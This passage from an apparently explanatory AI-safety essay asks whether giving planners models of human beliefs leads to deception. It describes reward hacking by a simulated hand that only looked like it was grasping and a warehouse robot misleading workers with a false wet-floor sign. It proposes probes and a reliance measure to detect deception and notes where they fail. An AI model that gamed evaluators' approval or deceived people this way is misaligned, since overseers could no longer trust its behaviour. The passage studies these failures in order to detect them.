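The counterargument is that helping people and avoiding harm to them both require predicting their behavior. A robot that can't tell when a pedestrian hasn't seen it will sometimes hit someone. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, that even a transport network is designed for human passengers, and that systems acting directly in the real world will probably need human models.

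A system that understands passengers should also produce more good designs, which changes the calculation about reviewers. In the example, if modelling people raised the share of good designs from 20% to 60%, a design that looked good would again have a 0.71 probability of being good. The argument about checking is therefore strongest where knowing about people helps a system impress reviewers but doesn't help much with the work itself, as in proving theorems.

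The main counterargument to keeping people out of a system's model concerns oversight. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), a conversation with Garrabrant, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah argues that a system whose reasoning people supervise will probably learn about its supervisors in order to satisfy them. He concludes that keeping people out of the model would mean giving up a kind of supervision that could make the system much safer.

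The simulated hand bears on both positions. It did not need a model of beliefs, so withholding one would not have prevented the failure. But it learned from a network that predicted human approval, which is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and its behaviour only looked good. Their argument about checking describes that case well. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, however, proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs as a remedy. A training process that accounted for the evaluators having only one view could treat their approval as evidence that the hand looked like it was grasping from the front, and seek better evidence before rewarding it.

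#### Limiting what the planner gains

The air hockey experiment suggests a third option, keeping the model but restricting what the planner can gain by using it. The simpler agent also predicted its opponent's next strategy, but it maximised only the current meeting's reward. It did not steer the striker, and it still blocked most of a human expert's shots.

This would not stop a deception that benefits the system immediately, like the sign on the dry floor. The system would also keep the knowledge and could use it if someone changed the objective, which is the risk that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. Even so, for robots that work around people, this approach seems more practical than trying to keep them ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal looks better suited to theorem proving or similar work, where a system loses little by not knowing about people.

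A direct test would train two planners with the same objective but different world models, only one of which had learned from video of people. If Kumar and Garrabrant are right, the planner with that model should mislead people more often from the start. The gap might shrink after long training with human approval as the reward, because the other planner could learn to mislead people by trial and error, as the hand did.

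### Could a probe give a warning?

Researchers could screen for harmful planners by training probes to detect when a planner's world model represents the goals or beliefs of the people around it. But a positive result would be weak evidence of harm, because helpful robots need the same information. Suppose that 1% of planners have an objective that rewards creating false beliefs in people, and that a probe finds belief information in 90% of those planners and 80% of the harmless ones. A positive result then raises the probability of a harmful objective from 1% to only about 1.1%.

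A probe would be more useful as a sign of what a system can now do. If belief information were absent from one version of a model and easy to read from the next, developers would have a reason to run tests for deception they might otherwise have skipped. A negative result would be less reassuring, since a model can hold the information in a form the probe misses.

A better alarm would check whether a plan depends on somebody being wrong. For each action, researchers could calculate

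reliance = score with the person's predicted belief − score with a correct belief

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points times the probability that a worker stays out of the aisle. With the sign on a dry floor, it predicts that a worker who believes the sign will stay out with probability 0.9, and that a worker who knows the floor is dry will stay out with probability 0.2. The reliance is 9 − 2 = 7. If there is a spill, the worker's belief is correct and the reliance is 0. It is also 0 if the robot parks across the aisle, because the worker's belief then makes no difference. The measure therefore detects deception but not other kinds of influence, including the siren.

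To calculate it, researchers would have to change the predicted belief inside the planner's model without changing anything else. Interventions on GridToM shifted belief-related activity inside video-language models with uneven results, which suggests that this is still difficult.

The simulated hand would pass both this test and a probe, because it had no prediction of anyone's belief for the test to change or the probe to find. Detecting the problem requires checking the behaviour itself, for example by showing evaluators the same episodes from a second camera not used in training. If approval drops sharply from the new angle, the agent has learned behaviour that looks right only from the first camera.
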